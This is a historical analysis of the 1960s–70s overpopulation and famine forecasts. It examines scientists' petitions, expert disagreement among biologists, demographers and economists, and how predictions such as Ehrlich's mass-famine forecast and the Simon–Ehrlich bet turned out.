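| Declaration by American Nobel laureates and business leaders | Early 1960s | 19 laureates, 27 business endorsers | 19 | Laureates in medicine (9), physics (6) and chemistry (4) |
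| Protest against the Pope's ban on contraception | December 1968 | More than 2,600, later 3,097 | 5 | Life sciences, 79 per cent |
| Menton Message | May 1971 | 2,200, from 23 countries | 4 | Biology and environmental science |

The biologist Julian Huxley and the president of Planned Parenthood, Cass Canfield, led the group that took the first statement to the UN Secretary-General. A newspaper report, *U.N. Urged To Halt Population Growth*, lists the novelist Somerset Maugham, the President of Pakistan and the World Bank president Eugene Black among the signatories. The signatories warned of "a dark age of human misery, famine, under-education and unrest" unless the world balanced its population and resources.

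Black appears again in the second statement, which Planned Parenthood quoted in a leaflet called *The Population Crisis*. The laureates cited his warning that population growth "threatens to nullify all our efforts to raise living standards" in many poor countries. None of the laureates had won his prize for work on population or harvests. Moore and Draper were among the business endorsers.

Ehrlich organised the third with two other biologists, Jeffrey Baker and Ernst Mayr, after Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic Church's ban on contraception in July 1968. They wrote that anything that hindered efforts to stop population growth promoted the starvation of "millions this year and many more millions in the next few decades". Kabel (2023) catalogued the signatures and published the letter that went out with the text. The organisers wrote to people they knew, people others had recommended,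 and people whose work suggested an interest, so the total shows that thousands of scientists agreed, but not what share of scientists did. Stephen Manley of the Canadian Forest Service refused to sign, saying medical or biological evidence would have been far more effective than an emotional pledge. The American Association for the Advancement of Science would not let the organisers issue a press release or set up a booth at its annual meeting. Baker later wrote to Ehrlich that signatures were still arriving and that he hoped Ehrlich would publicise them in his speeches.

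The fourth came out of a meeting at Menton in France, and The UNESCO Courier's *To our 3½ billion neighbours on planet Earth* (1971) printed it in full. Ehrlich and Huxley were among the signatories. It listed population as one of four dangers, along with pollution, resource depletion and war. The signatories thought large-scale famine was still a threat, and wanted programmes that would curb population growth while respecting civil rights. They added that the industrial countries were the most crowded when measured by their effect on the environment.

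None of these statements contained new data or a claim that mass famine could no longer be prevented. Thousands of scientists signed statements of concern about population, often in frightening language, but their signatures do not show that they agreed with the famine forecast.

### What the public thought

In 1959, long before Ehrlich, Gallup found that 75 per cent of Americans had heard or read about the great increase in population predicted for the world, but only 21 per cent were worried about it. By 1965 the share who were worried had risen to 30 per cent. George Gallup thought in 1963 that the usual reason for not worrying was some version of "nature will take care of things somehow".

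Polls found more concern when they worded the question differently. *A Study of the Relationship Between Attitudes Towards World Population Growth* (1973) reports Population Council polls in which 62 per cent of Americans in 1965 and 69 per cent in 1967 considered the growth of world population a serious problem. Evidently many people called it serious when asked but did not worry about it much. Barnett found in *Demographic factors in attitudes towards population growth and control* that concern also rose with education.

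In 1971, after Ehrlich's first year on television, 87 per cent of respondents told Gallup that American population growth was a problem, but only 41 per cent thought it needed immediate action. None of these polls included a question about whether people expected mass famine.

### Presidents, the World Bank and the United Nations

Moore's pamphlet reached the government through Draper. In 1958 President Eisenhower appointed Draper to lead a review of American military aid. Draper's committee, directly influenced by the pamphlet, recommended that the United States make limiting population growth part of its foreign policy. Eisenhower rejected the recommendation. According to Resources for the Future's *Room for How Many More*, he said in 1959 that birth control was not the government's business.

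Attitudes in Washington changed quickly after that. USAID began to set aside money for family planning in 1965, Merchant writes in a summary of her research for Big Think. Johnson was president at the time, and two years later he warned of "impending famine". Also in 1965, according to FEE, a libertarian foundation hostile to the campaign, Draper and his allies began working to change the food aid law so that countries with population policies would get more money.

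In July 1969 Richard Nixon became the first president to send Congress a message on population, even though the American birth rate had just fallen to the lowest level on record. He called population growth "one of the most serious challenges to human destiny". The Commission on Population Growth and the American Future placed those words at the front of *Population and the American Future* (1972). Time reported that Nixon asked for federal spending on birth control, then $64 million a year, to rise by $150 million after five years. In *Population Control*, a passage from one of his reports on foreign policy, he wrote that the world was rushing towards "a Malthusian nightmare", but added that this was surely not its destiny.

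Nixon also asked for the Commission on Population Growth and the American Future, which reached its own conclusions after two years of work. It found that further population growth would bring the United States no substantial benefit in the long run, and recommended that the country stabilise its population gradually and by voluntary means. This finding concerned prosperity and national problems in a rich country, not the mass starvation Ehrlich had predicted.

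Concern about population growth continued at the World Bank after Black left. One of his successors, Robert McNamara, welcomed India's mass sterilisation campaign of the mid-1970s with the words "at long last". Kovarik (2026) writes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that the United Nations' first conference on the environment, held in Stockholm in 1972, ranked population growth with pollution and underdevelopment among the most urgent items on the world's agenda.

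Poorer countries were harder to persuade. At the UN's population conference in 1974, Draper wanted every country to adopt a birth-rate target, while the Population Council wanted governments to promise contraception to anyone who asked for it. Non-aligned, communist and Catholic countries rejected both proposals. The non-aligned countries demanded better terms of trade instead, although many had already accepted American help with family planning.

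## Did the relevant experts agree?

Statements on population drew thousands of signatures from scientists, but most of the people who signed the largest one were life scientists. Demographers were the experts on how populations grow, and agricultural scientists and economists were the experts on food and poverty. Merchant argues that histories of the period create an "illusion of scientific consensus" because they leave demographers out or include only the few who sided with the biologists.

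### Biologists against demographers

The disagreement began in the 1920s as one about method. Raymond Pearl treated a national population as a single organism growing towards a limit. Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka, statisticians at the Metropolitan Life Insurance company, built it up from the ages of the people in it. On their approach, the number of births in a year is

B = Σ Wₐ · fₐ

where Wₐ is the number of women aged a, fₐ is the average number of children that women of that age have in a year, and the sum runs over all ages. Adding up the fₐ alone gives the total fertility rate. The method can show whether a country has many births because its families are large or because it happens to have many young women, which Pearl's curve cannot. It also contains no maximum population.

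Pearl took slowing population growth as a sign that the United States was filling up, but Dublin and Lotka feared that the country would soon have too few people. Merchant notes that their politics differed along the same lines, with Pearl and Edward East wanting to restrict immigration and Dublin and Lotka opposing restriction. Private and public funders preferred Dublin and Lotka's approach, and by the end of the 1930s the young social scientists who used it were calling themselves demographers. They also got a forecast wrong, because they did not foresee the baby boom.

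After William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn revived the biologists' case in their bestsellers, the president of the Population Association of America, the demographers' professional society, devoted the dinner session of its 1949 meeting to criticism of the two books. In his 1968 presidential address to the same society, Ansley Coale argued that the United States should not campaign for fewer births. He complained that it had become fashionable to blame population growth for almost every national failure, and pointed out that a country with half as many people could still poison its air and water if it let them dump waste freely. At the society's 1970 meeting, Frank Notestein showed that pollution had grown much faster than population, and called population control a distraction from fighting pollution directly. Philip Hauser of the University of Chicago called the population explosion "a smoke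 screen" for slums and racism.

The hostility was mutual. In 1969 Ehrlich told a colleague that the leaders of the Population Council hated his guts. An internal Council memorandum the next year described his group, Zero Population Growth, as "a cult paying lip service to ecology". Demographers said little about this in public, partly because the alarm helped fund their work.

Kingsley Davis is the exception in Merchant's account. He took research money from Osborn's Conservation Foundation, and in 1955 the two men wrote articles for The Wall Street Journal that blamed starvation in poor countries on population growth. Merchant thinks historians have mistaken Davis for a typical demographer, and says he retreated from the mainstream after leaving Princeton in 1948. But he was hardly an outsider, since the Population Association made him its president in the early 1960s. He also wasn't the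 only demographer to use frightening language. *U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning*, a literature review from the period, quotes Nathan Keyfitz's warning that at then-current rates the world could approach 18 billion people in 2050, more than half the number it could ever sustain "at a level of chronic near-starvation for all".

The demographers Merchant quotes mainly denied that the United States had too many people, that population size caused its pollution, and that governments should limit childbearing. She shows convincingly that no consensus existed on those points. Few of the objections concern famine in Asia, so they don't establish what most demographers thought of the famine forecast.

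### The demographers' own version of overpopulation

Merchant does not claim that the demographers were right. Like the biologists, they held that fast population growth kept countries poor, and she thinks their account helped to justify repressive programmes. Biologists such as Ehrlich worried about shortages of food, land and clean water, whereas the demographers worried about a shortage of capital, such as machines, roads, irrigation works and schools.

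Coale and Edgar Hoover's 1958 study of India set out the reasoning:

1. When births are high, each worker has more children to support, so households save less.
2. More of what the country does save goes on schools and housing for the extra children, and less on factories and irrigation.
3. When the children grow up, the country has to spread its equipment over more workers.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a country saves 10 per cent of its income and needs three rupees of new capital to produce one more rupee of income a year. Its total income grows by 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 per cent a year. If the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, income per head rises by 0.8 per cent. If the population grows by 1.5 per cent, income per head rises by 1.8 per cent. After thirty years, the average person is about 35 per cent richer than with the faster population growth.

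In this example only capital produces income, so an extra worker adds nothing. Coale and Hoover assumed much the same for the thirty years they simulated. That was reasonable for the first fifteen years or so, because the extra children would be too young to work, but less so afterwards. The size of their result depended heavily on this assumption, which later economists changed.

### Two demographers, one Korean programme

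Demographers also disagreed about whether birth rates would fall. In 1967 two of them reached opposite conclusions, both relying partly on evidence from a South Korean birth control programme with about 2,200 field workers.

Davis, in *Population Policy*, thought family planning programmes could not do what their supporters expected. More than 30 countries were trying or planning to slow their population growth, and nearly all had chosen family planning. But family planning only helps couples have the number of children they want, and surveys in poor countries found that couples wanted many, so preventing every unwanted birth would still leave very fast growth. Even if South Korea met its official target of 1.2 per cent annual growth by 1980, growth at that rate would double its population in 60 years. Davis argued that governments would have to change the social and economic reasons for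 having large families.

Bogue, in *The End of the Population Explosion*, was impressed by how quickly Koreans had taken up contraception. In three years the share of couples using it had gone from almost nothing to 21 per cent in the towns and 14 per cent in the countryside. In one project in Seoul, about a fifth of the married women of childbearing age accepted a method within fifteen months. Surveys around the world found that most couples with three living children wanted no more. Donald Bogue, who taught at the University of Chicago, accused his fellow demographers of having "terrorized themselves, each other, and the public" with projections that assumed recent trends would continue. He made three forecasts of his own:

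- World population growth had begun to slow in about 1965, and would slow further every year.
- It would be at or near zero by about 2000.
- Any worldwide shortage of food would be mild and short, although severe local famines were quite probable in countries such as India and China unless other countries took emergency measures.

Bogue was right that the growth rate was passing its peak, which came in 1963, but badly wrong about how fast it would fall. If it had fallen steadily from 2 per cent in 1968 to zero in 2000, the world would have had about 4.8 billion people that year, but it had more than six billion. The population is still growing, and *Population decline* projects a peak of around 10 billion before the end of this century. The official projections, which Bogue had hoped to improve on, turned out much more accurate than his.

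One reason is that he extrapolated too. He calculated that if the share of Korean couples using contraception rose by two percentage points a year, growth there would be near zero within 35 years. His calculation left out the large generation of future parents who had already been born. Outside China, the population of the developing countries was still growing by 2.4 per cent a year in the early 1980s, barely below the 2.5 per cent of the late 1960s, according to *Population Growth and Economic Development*, a 1986 report by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences.

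Yet Bogue's forecast about food was far better than Ehrlich's. Bogue overestimated the fall in births by more than a billion people, but he was still right that the world would avoid mass famine, because harvests mattered more than birth rates over those decades. Davis underestimated how far families would shrink. The average number of children per woman in developing countries fell from 6.2 in the early 1950s to 4.1 in the early 1980s, whatever part the family planning programmes played.

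### Economists who doubted the Malthusian argument

Several economists rejected the assumption that food output could not keep up. Colin Clark, in *Population Growth and Land Use* (1967), calculated that the world's farmland could feed 47 billion people on an American diet, about nine times East's limit. His figure assumed that all farmers used the best methods of the day. Most Indian farmers had neither the fertiliser nor the money to buy it, so the figure is a weak answer to someone worried about the next ten years.

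Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, gave a reason to expect farmers to change their methods. *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) reversed Malthus's argument by treating population growth as a cause of higher food output as well as a consequence of it. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, grow crops for a year or two and then leave it for twenty years to recover, which takes little work. As the population grows, they have to return to each patch sooner, so they start to weed, plough, spread manure and irrigate, until they harvest the same field every year or even twice a year. Each step yields more food per acre but usually takes more hours of work per sack of grain. Farmers may therefore know of a higher-yielding method for generations and adopt it only when population growth forces them to.

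Her evidence came from changes that had often taken centuries, whereas death rates in the 1950s had fallen within a few years. She showed that step three of Malthus's argument was not a law, but she did not show that farmers in any particular country would adapt quickly enough.

In 1967 Simon Kuznets, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, examined national accounts and reported little sign that income per head had grown more slowly in poor countries with faster population growth. The National Academy of Sciences acknowledged the same lack of correlation in its 1971 report. This was evidence against the view that population growth was the main obstacle to development, but it does not show that population growth was harmless, because other causes can hide an effect. For example, a country that controls malaria will have faster population growth but also healthier, more productive workers,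 and the gain in productivity may cancel the harm from population growth.

Julian Simon went furthest in disputing the alarm. He argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that more people bring short-term costs but long-term gains. When a growing population makes a material scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, better methods and substitutes. He thought that what they find usually leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never occurred, and that more people also means more inventors and larger markets.

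Of these economists, only Simon made forecasts that could be checked within a few years. He expected raw materials to become cheaper, and won a bet with Ehrlich about the prices of five metals in the 1980s. But he published his theory after the famines were supposed to have happened, so the forecasters of 1968 could not have ignored it.

### Disputes over pollution and world models

Biologists were divided as well. Barry Commoner, who was as alarmed about the environment as Ehrlich, denied that population growth was the main cause of the damage. The dispute turned on an identity that Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren helped to make standard:

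impact = population × consumption per person × damage per unit of consumption

If a country's population rises by 40 per cent while its pollution increases tenfold, the other two factors must together have increased about sevenfold. Commoner found in 1971 that American pollution since the Second World War had followed this pattern. According to Merchant, Commoner concluded that the increase came almost entirely from new production methods and higher consumption per person. Ehrlich and Holdren attacked such views in an article that year, calling complacency about American population growth "unjustified and counterproductive". They had a point that extra people make every other kind of growth more damaging, because the factors multiply. But only measurements can show which factor has changed most, and for the post-war United States they supported Commoner's conclusion.

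The computer models of the early 1970s drew criticism mainly from economists and specialists in science policy. A group at the University of Sussex reran World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, and published the results in *Models of Doom* (1973). Their main objection concerned technology. Meadows and colleagues had tested technical improvements, but mostly as one-off gains, while letting population and industry keep growing by a percentage each year. Under those rules growth always wins in the end. If a stock of resources would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g, it will last

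T = ln(1 + gS) / g

years. World3 started with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate. With use growing by 2 per cent a year, they last about 90. But if industry also learns to get by with 2 per cent less material per unit of output each year, the stock lasts 250 years again. When the Sussex group let resources and pollution control improve continuously, the collapse receded or disappeared.

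Meadows and colleagues replied that such steady improvement wasn't guaranteed either, and that it would cost something. Each side was right to question the other's assumption. The warning based on the model depended on a guess about technology that no one could yet check.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, made a harsher criticism the same year in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. The paper examined an earlier model by Jay Forrester, from which World3 had developed. Nordhaus objected that none of the model's relationships were drawn from actual data, and that it had no prices to make people economise on scarce materials. Forrester's team answered that Nordhaus had misread some of the equations, particularly the one linking births to living standards, but said less about the missing data. The National Research Council later described the exercise behind *The Limits to Growth*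 as "elaborate but essentially mechanical".

These critics argued only that the models could not show that a collapse was coming. None of them forecast that all would be well, so the decades since without a collapse do not test their claim.

### Where agricultural scientists stood

There is less evidence for agricultural scientists, and it comes mostly from individuals and one official panel. William Paddock was certain that famine would come, President Johnson's panel believed a huge effort could prevent it, and Raymond Ewell's view was in between. Even Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, called it only a temporary success in his 1970 Nobel lecture and said population growth had to slow. So specialists in food production were widely concerned about population, but they disagreed about how much time was left.

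### Official opinion from 1971 to 1986

The Academy's 1971 report estimated that if the birth rate in poor countries fell from about 40 per thousand people to 30, their income per head would double in 18 years instead of a little over 25. That is roughly one percentage point of extra growth a year.

Fifteen years later the National Research Council considered a fall of the same size, from 37 births per thousand to 27, and arrived at about half the benefit. The conclusion of *Population Growth and Economic Development* gives the calculation, which assumes that workers as well as machines produce income. In a common form of the model,

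Y = A · K^0.5 · L^0.5

where Y is national income, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A stands for technology. Income per worker then depends on the square root of capital per worker. If the workforce grows by one percentage point less a year, income per head grows by half a point more. After thirty years that makes people 16 per cent richer, since e^(0.005 × 30) ≈ 1.16. The Council called this a substantial gain, but nowhere near enough to make a poor country rich.

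The Council still concluded that "on balance" slower population growth would help most developing countries. It expected slower growth to reduce damage to forests, water and other resources that nobody owns, and to improve each child's health and schooling. It found little evidence that countries with more children save less, which was part of Coale and Hoover's argument. It also thought institutions mattered more than the number of people. Slower population growth had probably raised farm incomes in China a little, but after the government reformed agriculture in 1979, real incomes in the countryside rose by 15 per cent a year for five years. The Council concluded that the Bengal famine of 1942–43 and the Bangladesh famine of 1973–74 happened mainly because labourers could no longer afford food, and that hoarding made the famines worse.

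Later writers have read this report in opposite ways. Merchant and Grace (2024), in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, cite research from the 1980s that found no automatic link between population growth and economic growth, and conclude that demographers had constructed the problem from "incomplete data supplemented by racist assumptions". That goes too far on the economics, because the Council reviewed the same research and lowered the estimated benefit without reducing it to zero.

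Economists who welcomed the milder view tried to spread it. In *The Population Explosion*, Kelley (1986) presented what he called the report's "revisionist" conclusions to the annual meeting of America's plant pathologists that August. The conclusions seem not to have spread widely. *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?*, an essay written after the 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, complains that, apart from a few scholarly reviews, the report had been ignored.

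### What scientists thought later

Concern about overpopulation outlasted the failed famine forecast. In the autumn of 2014 the Pew Research Center asked American members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, to choose between two statements about population growth. Pew's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists' Views* (2015) reports that 82 per cent chose the one that called it a major problem because "there won't be enough food and resources to go around", while 17 per cent thought people would find a way to stretch the world's resources. Among the general public, 59 per cent chose the first statement.

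Worry varied somewhat by field, from 87 per cent of earth scientists and 84 per cent of biomedical scientists down to 72 per cent of engineers, which may reflect engineers' greater confidence in technical solutions. Fewer than one in five of the members Pew invited took part, and half of those who did were biomedical scientists. The question also gave no date and no middle option. Someone who worried about crowded schools or vanishing species but not about food could express that only by choosing the statement about shortages.

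Demographers answered differently. In *Population and Climate Change*, van Dalen and Henkens (2021) report a 2020 survey of members of the European demographers' association. In that survey, 31 per cent agreed that the world already had more people than the Earth could support, and 45 per cent disagreed. The results had been similar in 2009. The percentages are not directly comparable with Pew's, because Pew's question was about the future rather than the present. Still, the two surveys suggest that the old division persists, with scientists in general more worried about population than demographers are.

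### Which claims had expert support

The table orders the main claims of the 1960s and 1970s from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Support at the time | Experts who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The world will add billions of people by 2000 | Nearly universal | Bogue, who expected growth to slow much faster |
| Fast growth makes it harder for poor countries to develop | Broad: most leading demographers, many economists, the National Academy of Sciences | Clark; Kuznets doubted the size of the effect; Simon later denied it for the long run |
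| Hunger calls for a large and urgent effort | Broad, including the President's panel and many agricultural scientists | Few |
| Population growth is the main cause of environmental damage | Many biologists | Commoner, Coale, Notestein |
| Governments must go beyond voluntary family planning | Ehrlich, Davis and their allies | The Population Council and most leading demographers |
| Mass famine is unavoidable | Ehrlich, the Paddocks and some supporters | Bogue; the President's panel recommended a plan to prevent it |

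The population concern therefore came close to a consensus, though the experts who shared it probably overestimated the economic harm. The famine forecast had eminent supporters but was not close to a consensus, and neither the National Academy of Sciences nor the President's panel adopted it. In 1970, experts broadly agreed that poor countries would benefit from lower birth rates and needed a great deal of help to grow more food. The claim that hundreds of millions were certain to starve came from a few famous authors and did not represent the view of their professions.

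## How did the predictions fare?

The forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s were accurate about population size but badly wrong about how many people would starve. The table gives the outcomes of the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UN experts, 1960: six to seven billion people within 40 years | Six billion in 1999 | Right |
| Ehrlich, 1968: a substantial rise in the world death rate | A fall of about a third by 2021 | Wrong |
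| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s | Between three and four million | Wrong by a factor of about 60 |
| The Paddocks, 1967: food crises by 1975, with too little American grain to save everyone | A world grain shortage and several famines, but no mass famine in the three countries they called hopeless | Partly right |
| Raymond Ewell, cited by Ehrlich: India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India added about 160 million and fed them | Wrong |
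| Ehrlich, 1980: five metals will cost more in 1990 | All five cost less | Wrong, partly through bad luck |
| Meadows and colleagues, 1972: collapse within a hundred years if trends continue | About half the period is left | Undecided |

### The death rate

On the first page of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". In *Why Should We Thank Neil Armstrong for Our Daily Bread?*, Fourie puts the rate at 13.52 deaths per thousand people in 1968 and 8.76 in 2021, the second year of the Covid pandemic. If 200 million people had starved over the 1970s, the rate would have risen to about 18.

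Crude death rates depend partly on age, so a country full of young people can have a low rate even when its health care is poor. The world's population grew older over those decades, which on its own would have raised the rate. Life expectancy, which does not depend on the mix of ages, rose from under 56 years to over 73, according to UN figures that the political economist Nicholas Eberstadt cites in *Insect-ifying Humanity* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026).

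### Famine deaths

The World Peace Foundation, a research group at Tufts University, lists famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. The count includes deaths from the epidemics that come with famine but excludes deaths from chronic hunger, as Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) explains. The foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* reports that famines on this scale killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than nine million between 1970 and 2022. The Chinese famine of 1958–62 accounts for 30 to 36 million of the earlier deaths.

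These are the best-known famines of the period that Ehrlich's forecasts covered, with Biafra, which came just before it:

| Famine | Estimated deaths | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Biafra (Nigeria), 1968–70 | 1.3 to 1.75 million | Blockade, war, flight of civilians |
| The Sahel, 1969–74 | About 100,000 | Drought, poverty of nomadic herders |
| Ethiopia, 1973–74 | 40,000 to 200,000 | Drought, feudal landholding |
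| Bangladesh, 1974 | 26,000 to 1.5 million | Floods, effects of civil war, loss of American food aid |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | About 1.2 million, out of 1.5 to 2 million deaths under the regime | Forced collectivisation and deliberate starvation by the Khmer Rouge |
| Ethiopia, 1983–85 | 400,000 to one million | War, drought, government policy |

Most of the causes, and the higher figures for Bangladesh and for Ethiopia in 1973–74, come from World Peace Foundation (2025). The higher figure for Biafra comes from the previous edition of the list, World Peace Foundation (2024). The lowest figure for Bangladesh is the government's count. If we take the higher estimates and add two smaller famines, in East Timor and in Henan, China, the famines of the 1970s killed about 3.3 million people, whereas Ehrlich's forecast implied at least 200 million deaths.

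None of these numbers is precise. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) warns that the methods for estimating deaths in African famines from the 1970s to the 1990s were often no better than those of a century earlier, and that data tend to be poorest for the most severe emergencies. But for the forecast to be right, the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of 60, and deaths on that scale would show up in the world's death rate.

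Eberstadt goes too far in the other direction when he writes that there were "no mass famines in the 1970s, nor have there been any since", and that killer governments cause the deadly hunger crises of our time. Floods and drought played a large part in the famines in Bangladesh and the Sahel. Large famines have become only slightly less frequent, breaking out about five times a decade until the middle of the twentieth century and about four times a decade since. They have moved from Asia and Europe to Africa, and they kill far fewer people. Since 1990 they have killed between three and five million people in all, although the World Peace Foundation finds that the toll has recently been rising again.

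### Amartya Sen on Bangladesh

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more grain per head during the famine year of 1974 than in the year before or the year after. The districts where most people starved were among the better supplied. The forecasters' reasoning implied that food per head would fall before people starved.

Sen looked instead at what a poor family could buy. For a labourer who owns no land,

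rice he can buy = (days of work × daily wage) / price of rice

In the summer of 1974, floods in Bangladesh covered the fields, and labourers lost the work of planting and tending them. The floods also damaged the crop due that winter, so traders expected a shortage and the price of rice shot up. Suppose a man finds work on half as many days as usual, at the same wage, while the price of rice doubles. He can now buy only a quarter as much rice, even if the country has as much as ever. The worst of the famine was over before the damaged crop was due. Meanwhile, the American government held back food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute to Cuba, so the Bangladeshi government had little grain to give away.

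In 1972–73, drought ruined harvests across the Indian state of Maharashtra, and the state government hired millions of people for public works so they could buy food. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, cited by the economics site Econlib (2014), attributes about 100,000 excess deaths in India to the drought. The country had well over 500 million people at the time.

Ehrlich and the Paddocks argued that population growth would reduce food per head, and that less food per head would cause mass death. Sen's study showed that the second step does not always hold, because people can starve while food per head rises and can survive a fall if they have wages or relief. The famines of the 1970s are therefore weak evidence for the Malthusian argument, even where they struck crowded countries. Harvests still mattered, since the fear of a bad one drove up food prices, which a government with full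 granaries could have brought down. Population growth may also have contributed by increasing the number of labourers competing for work. But that effect depends on jobs, land ownership and government policy, so nobody could have deduced a death toll from growth rates and harvest figures.

### The food crisis of 1972–74

For a while the forecast seemed to be coming true. The world had entered the 1970s with surplus grain and idle farmland. Then harvests failed in several countries in 1972, the Soviet Union bought huge amounts of grain, and the surplus disappeared. Lester Brown, in *The Food Prospect*, recalled that the whole world was "trying to make it from one harvest to the next". He judged the food supply less secure than at any time since the aftermath of the Second World War.

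The Paddocks' predictions for these years were more accurate than Ehrlich's. They predicted a food crisis by 1975, and one came, with famines in Ethiopia and Bangladesh. But it passed within a few years, and the United States did not have to abandon India, Egypt and Haiti to help countries it could save.

Ehrlich responded with more dire forecasts. In *The End of Affluence* (1974), quoted in Bauch's *The Bomb That Never Went Off*, he wrote that a billion or more people could starve to death. He also forecast "a genuine age of scarcity" before 1985, with many key minerals close to running out. His forecasts for rich countries did no better. According to *Population decline*, he predicted in a 1971 speech that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of impoverished islands with some 70 million hungry people. In 2000 the country had about 59 million people, and hunger was not one of its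 main problems.

### David Lam's review

David Lam, an economist at the University of Michigan, gave the most thorough assessment of the period in his 2011 presidential address to the Population Association of America. He examined what happened to food, raw materials, poverty and schooling as the world's population doubled between 1960 and 1999, the fastest growth in history.

World food production grew faster than population in every decade. In the newspaper article *A lot of people?*, Lam put food production per person in 2009 at 41 per cent above its 1961 level. In developing countries, the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 50 per cent in 1981 to 25 per cent in 2005. About a third of Indian girls born in 1960 finished primary school, compared with about three quarters of those born in 1990.

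The rise in schooling is the most surprising result, because the number of school-age children in many poor countries was growing by 3 or 4 per cent a year. Coale and Hoover had warned in 1958 that so many children would strain a poor country's savings. Yet the University of Michigan's *World Population Day* (2011) reports that 16- and 17-year-olds in Brazil averaged 4.3 more years of schooling in 2000 than in 1960. Smaller families cannot fully explain this, since Brazilian children with ten siblings in 2000 had more schooling than children with one sibling in 1960.

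Lam gave both economic and demographic explanations. The Green Revolution raised harvests, cities absorbed much of the added population, fertility fell, and parents and governments invested more in each child. He did not claim that the process was automatic, and he noted that Africa had done worse than other regions.

Other evidence supports him on food. *Agricultural productivity* reports that farm output tripled in the half century after 1961, while the area under cultivation grew by only 12 per cent. Pimentel and Wilson (2005) were gloomier in *World Population, Agriculture, and Malnutrition*, noting that cropland per person had fallen by more than half since 1960 and that grain output per person had been falling for 20 years. The fall in cropland per person mostly reflects the same rise in yields, since higher yields mean that less land is needed to feed each person. The fall in grain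 output per person was a more serious warning, but it has since reversed.

If demand was outrunning supply, food should have become more expensive, but two price comparisons don't suggest that it did. Eberstadt reports that maize, rice and wheat cost less than half as much in 2024 as in 1968, after adjusting for inflation. But in later work, Lam found that the price of food as a whole, including meat, dairy products, vegetable oils and sugar, was very similar in 2020 and 1960.

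Hunger fell more slowly than the growth in food output might suggest. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that roughly a third of people in developing countries were undernourished in about 1970 and roughly an eighth in the mid-2010s. Because the population had grown so much, the number of hungry people fell far less, from around 900 million to a little under 800 million.

Stan Becker, a demographer at Johns Hopkins University, accepted nearly all of Lam's figures but rejected his conclusion. In his reply, Becker objected that Lam had looked only at human beings and virtually ignored the world's ecosystems, with one paragraph out of eighty on global warming. The criticism is fair, since Lam's address was about how "the world" survived, but it doesn't undermine his findings on food and poverty.

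### India

Louis Bean, whom Ehrlich cited, expected India's grain harvest to stay between 88 and 96 million tons for two or three years. He was right in the short run. By official Indian figures, the harvest was 95 million tonnes in 1967–68 and 94 million the next year, but it reached 108 million in 1970–71 and about 130 million in 1980–81.

Ewell reckoned that India's food output had to grow by 2.6 per cent a year. The grain harvest grew by only about 2.4 per cent a year between 1967–68 and 1980–81, but the population also grew more slowly than he had assumed. Bauch puts the increase by 1980 at roughly 160 million people, or about 2.1 per cent a year. Grain per head therefore rose by about 4 per cent in thirteen years. India narrowly escaped the forecast in its first decade, and somewhat worse harvests would have left people with less grain each than in 1968.

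India's food production later moved further ahead of its population growth. By Lam's figures, India produced 37 per cent more food per person in 2009 than in 1961, even though it had 2.6 times as many people. In 2017 it harvested a record 276 million tonnes of grain. Harold Brown, a commentator for a think tank in Georgia, notes that the area planted with grain had hardly changed since 1961.

Ehrlich had also doubted that India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". Bauch dates self-sufficiency to some time in the 1970s. Ehrlich may have been right to doubt the year, since India was importing large amounts of grain again in the mid-1970s, but he was wrong to doubt that it would ever happen.

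### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon measured scarcity by price and expected raw materials to become cheaper. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw material and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that the price would fall by then. Ehrlich said he would accept the "astonishing offer before other greedy people jump in". With the help of two physicists, John Holdren and John Harte, he chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

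The bet began on 29 September 1980, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2021), an economist's blog. The two sides notionally bought $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all, and agreed to see what the same quantities would cost ten years later, after inflation. In simplified form, Ehrlich's winnings would be

W = Σ 200 × (pᵢ,₁₉₉₀ / pᵢ,₁₉₈₀ − 1)

where pᵢ is the inflation-adjusted price of metal i and the sum runs over all five. If W was positive, Simon would pay Ehrlich that amount, and if it was negative, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The terms favoured Ehrlich in one respect. He could lose at most $1,000, even if the metals became worthless, whereas Simon's possible losses had no limit.

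The world's population grew by about 850 million during the 1980s, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, yet the price of every metal in the bet fell. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich called the bet trivial and said it had measured the wrong thing. He had not raised this objection when he accepted, but it has merit, because metal prices are at best an indirect test of whether people will have enough to eat. The famine forecast had already failed by the time the two men made the bet.

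### Was Simon lucky?

Metal prices depend on recessions, wars, cartels and speculation as well as scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, therefore ran the same bet over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent. The decade that began in 1980 was one of the 15 worst for him. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59 per cent of the bets.

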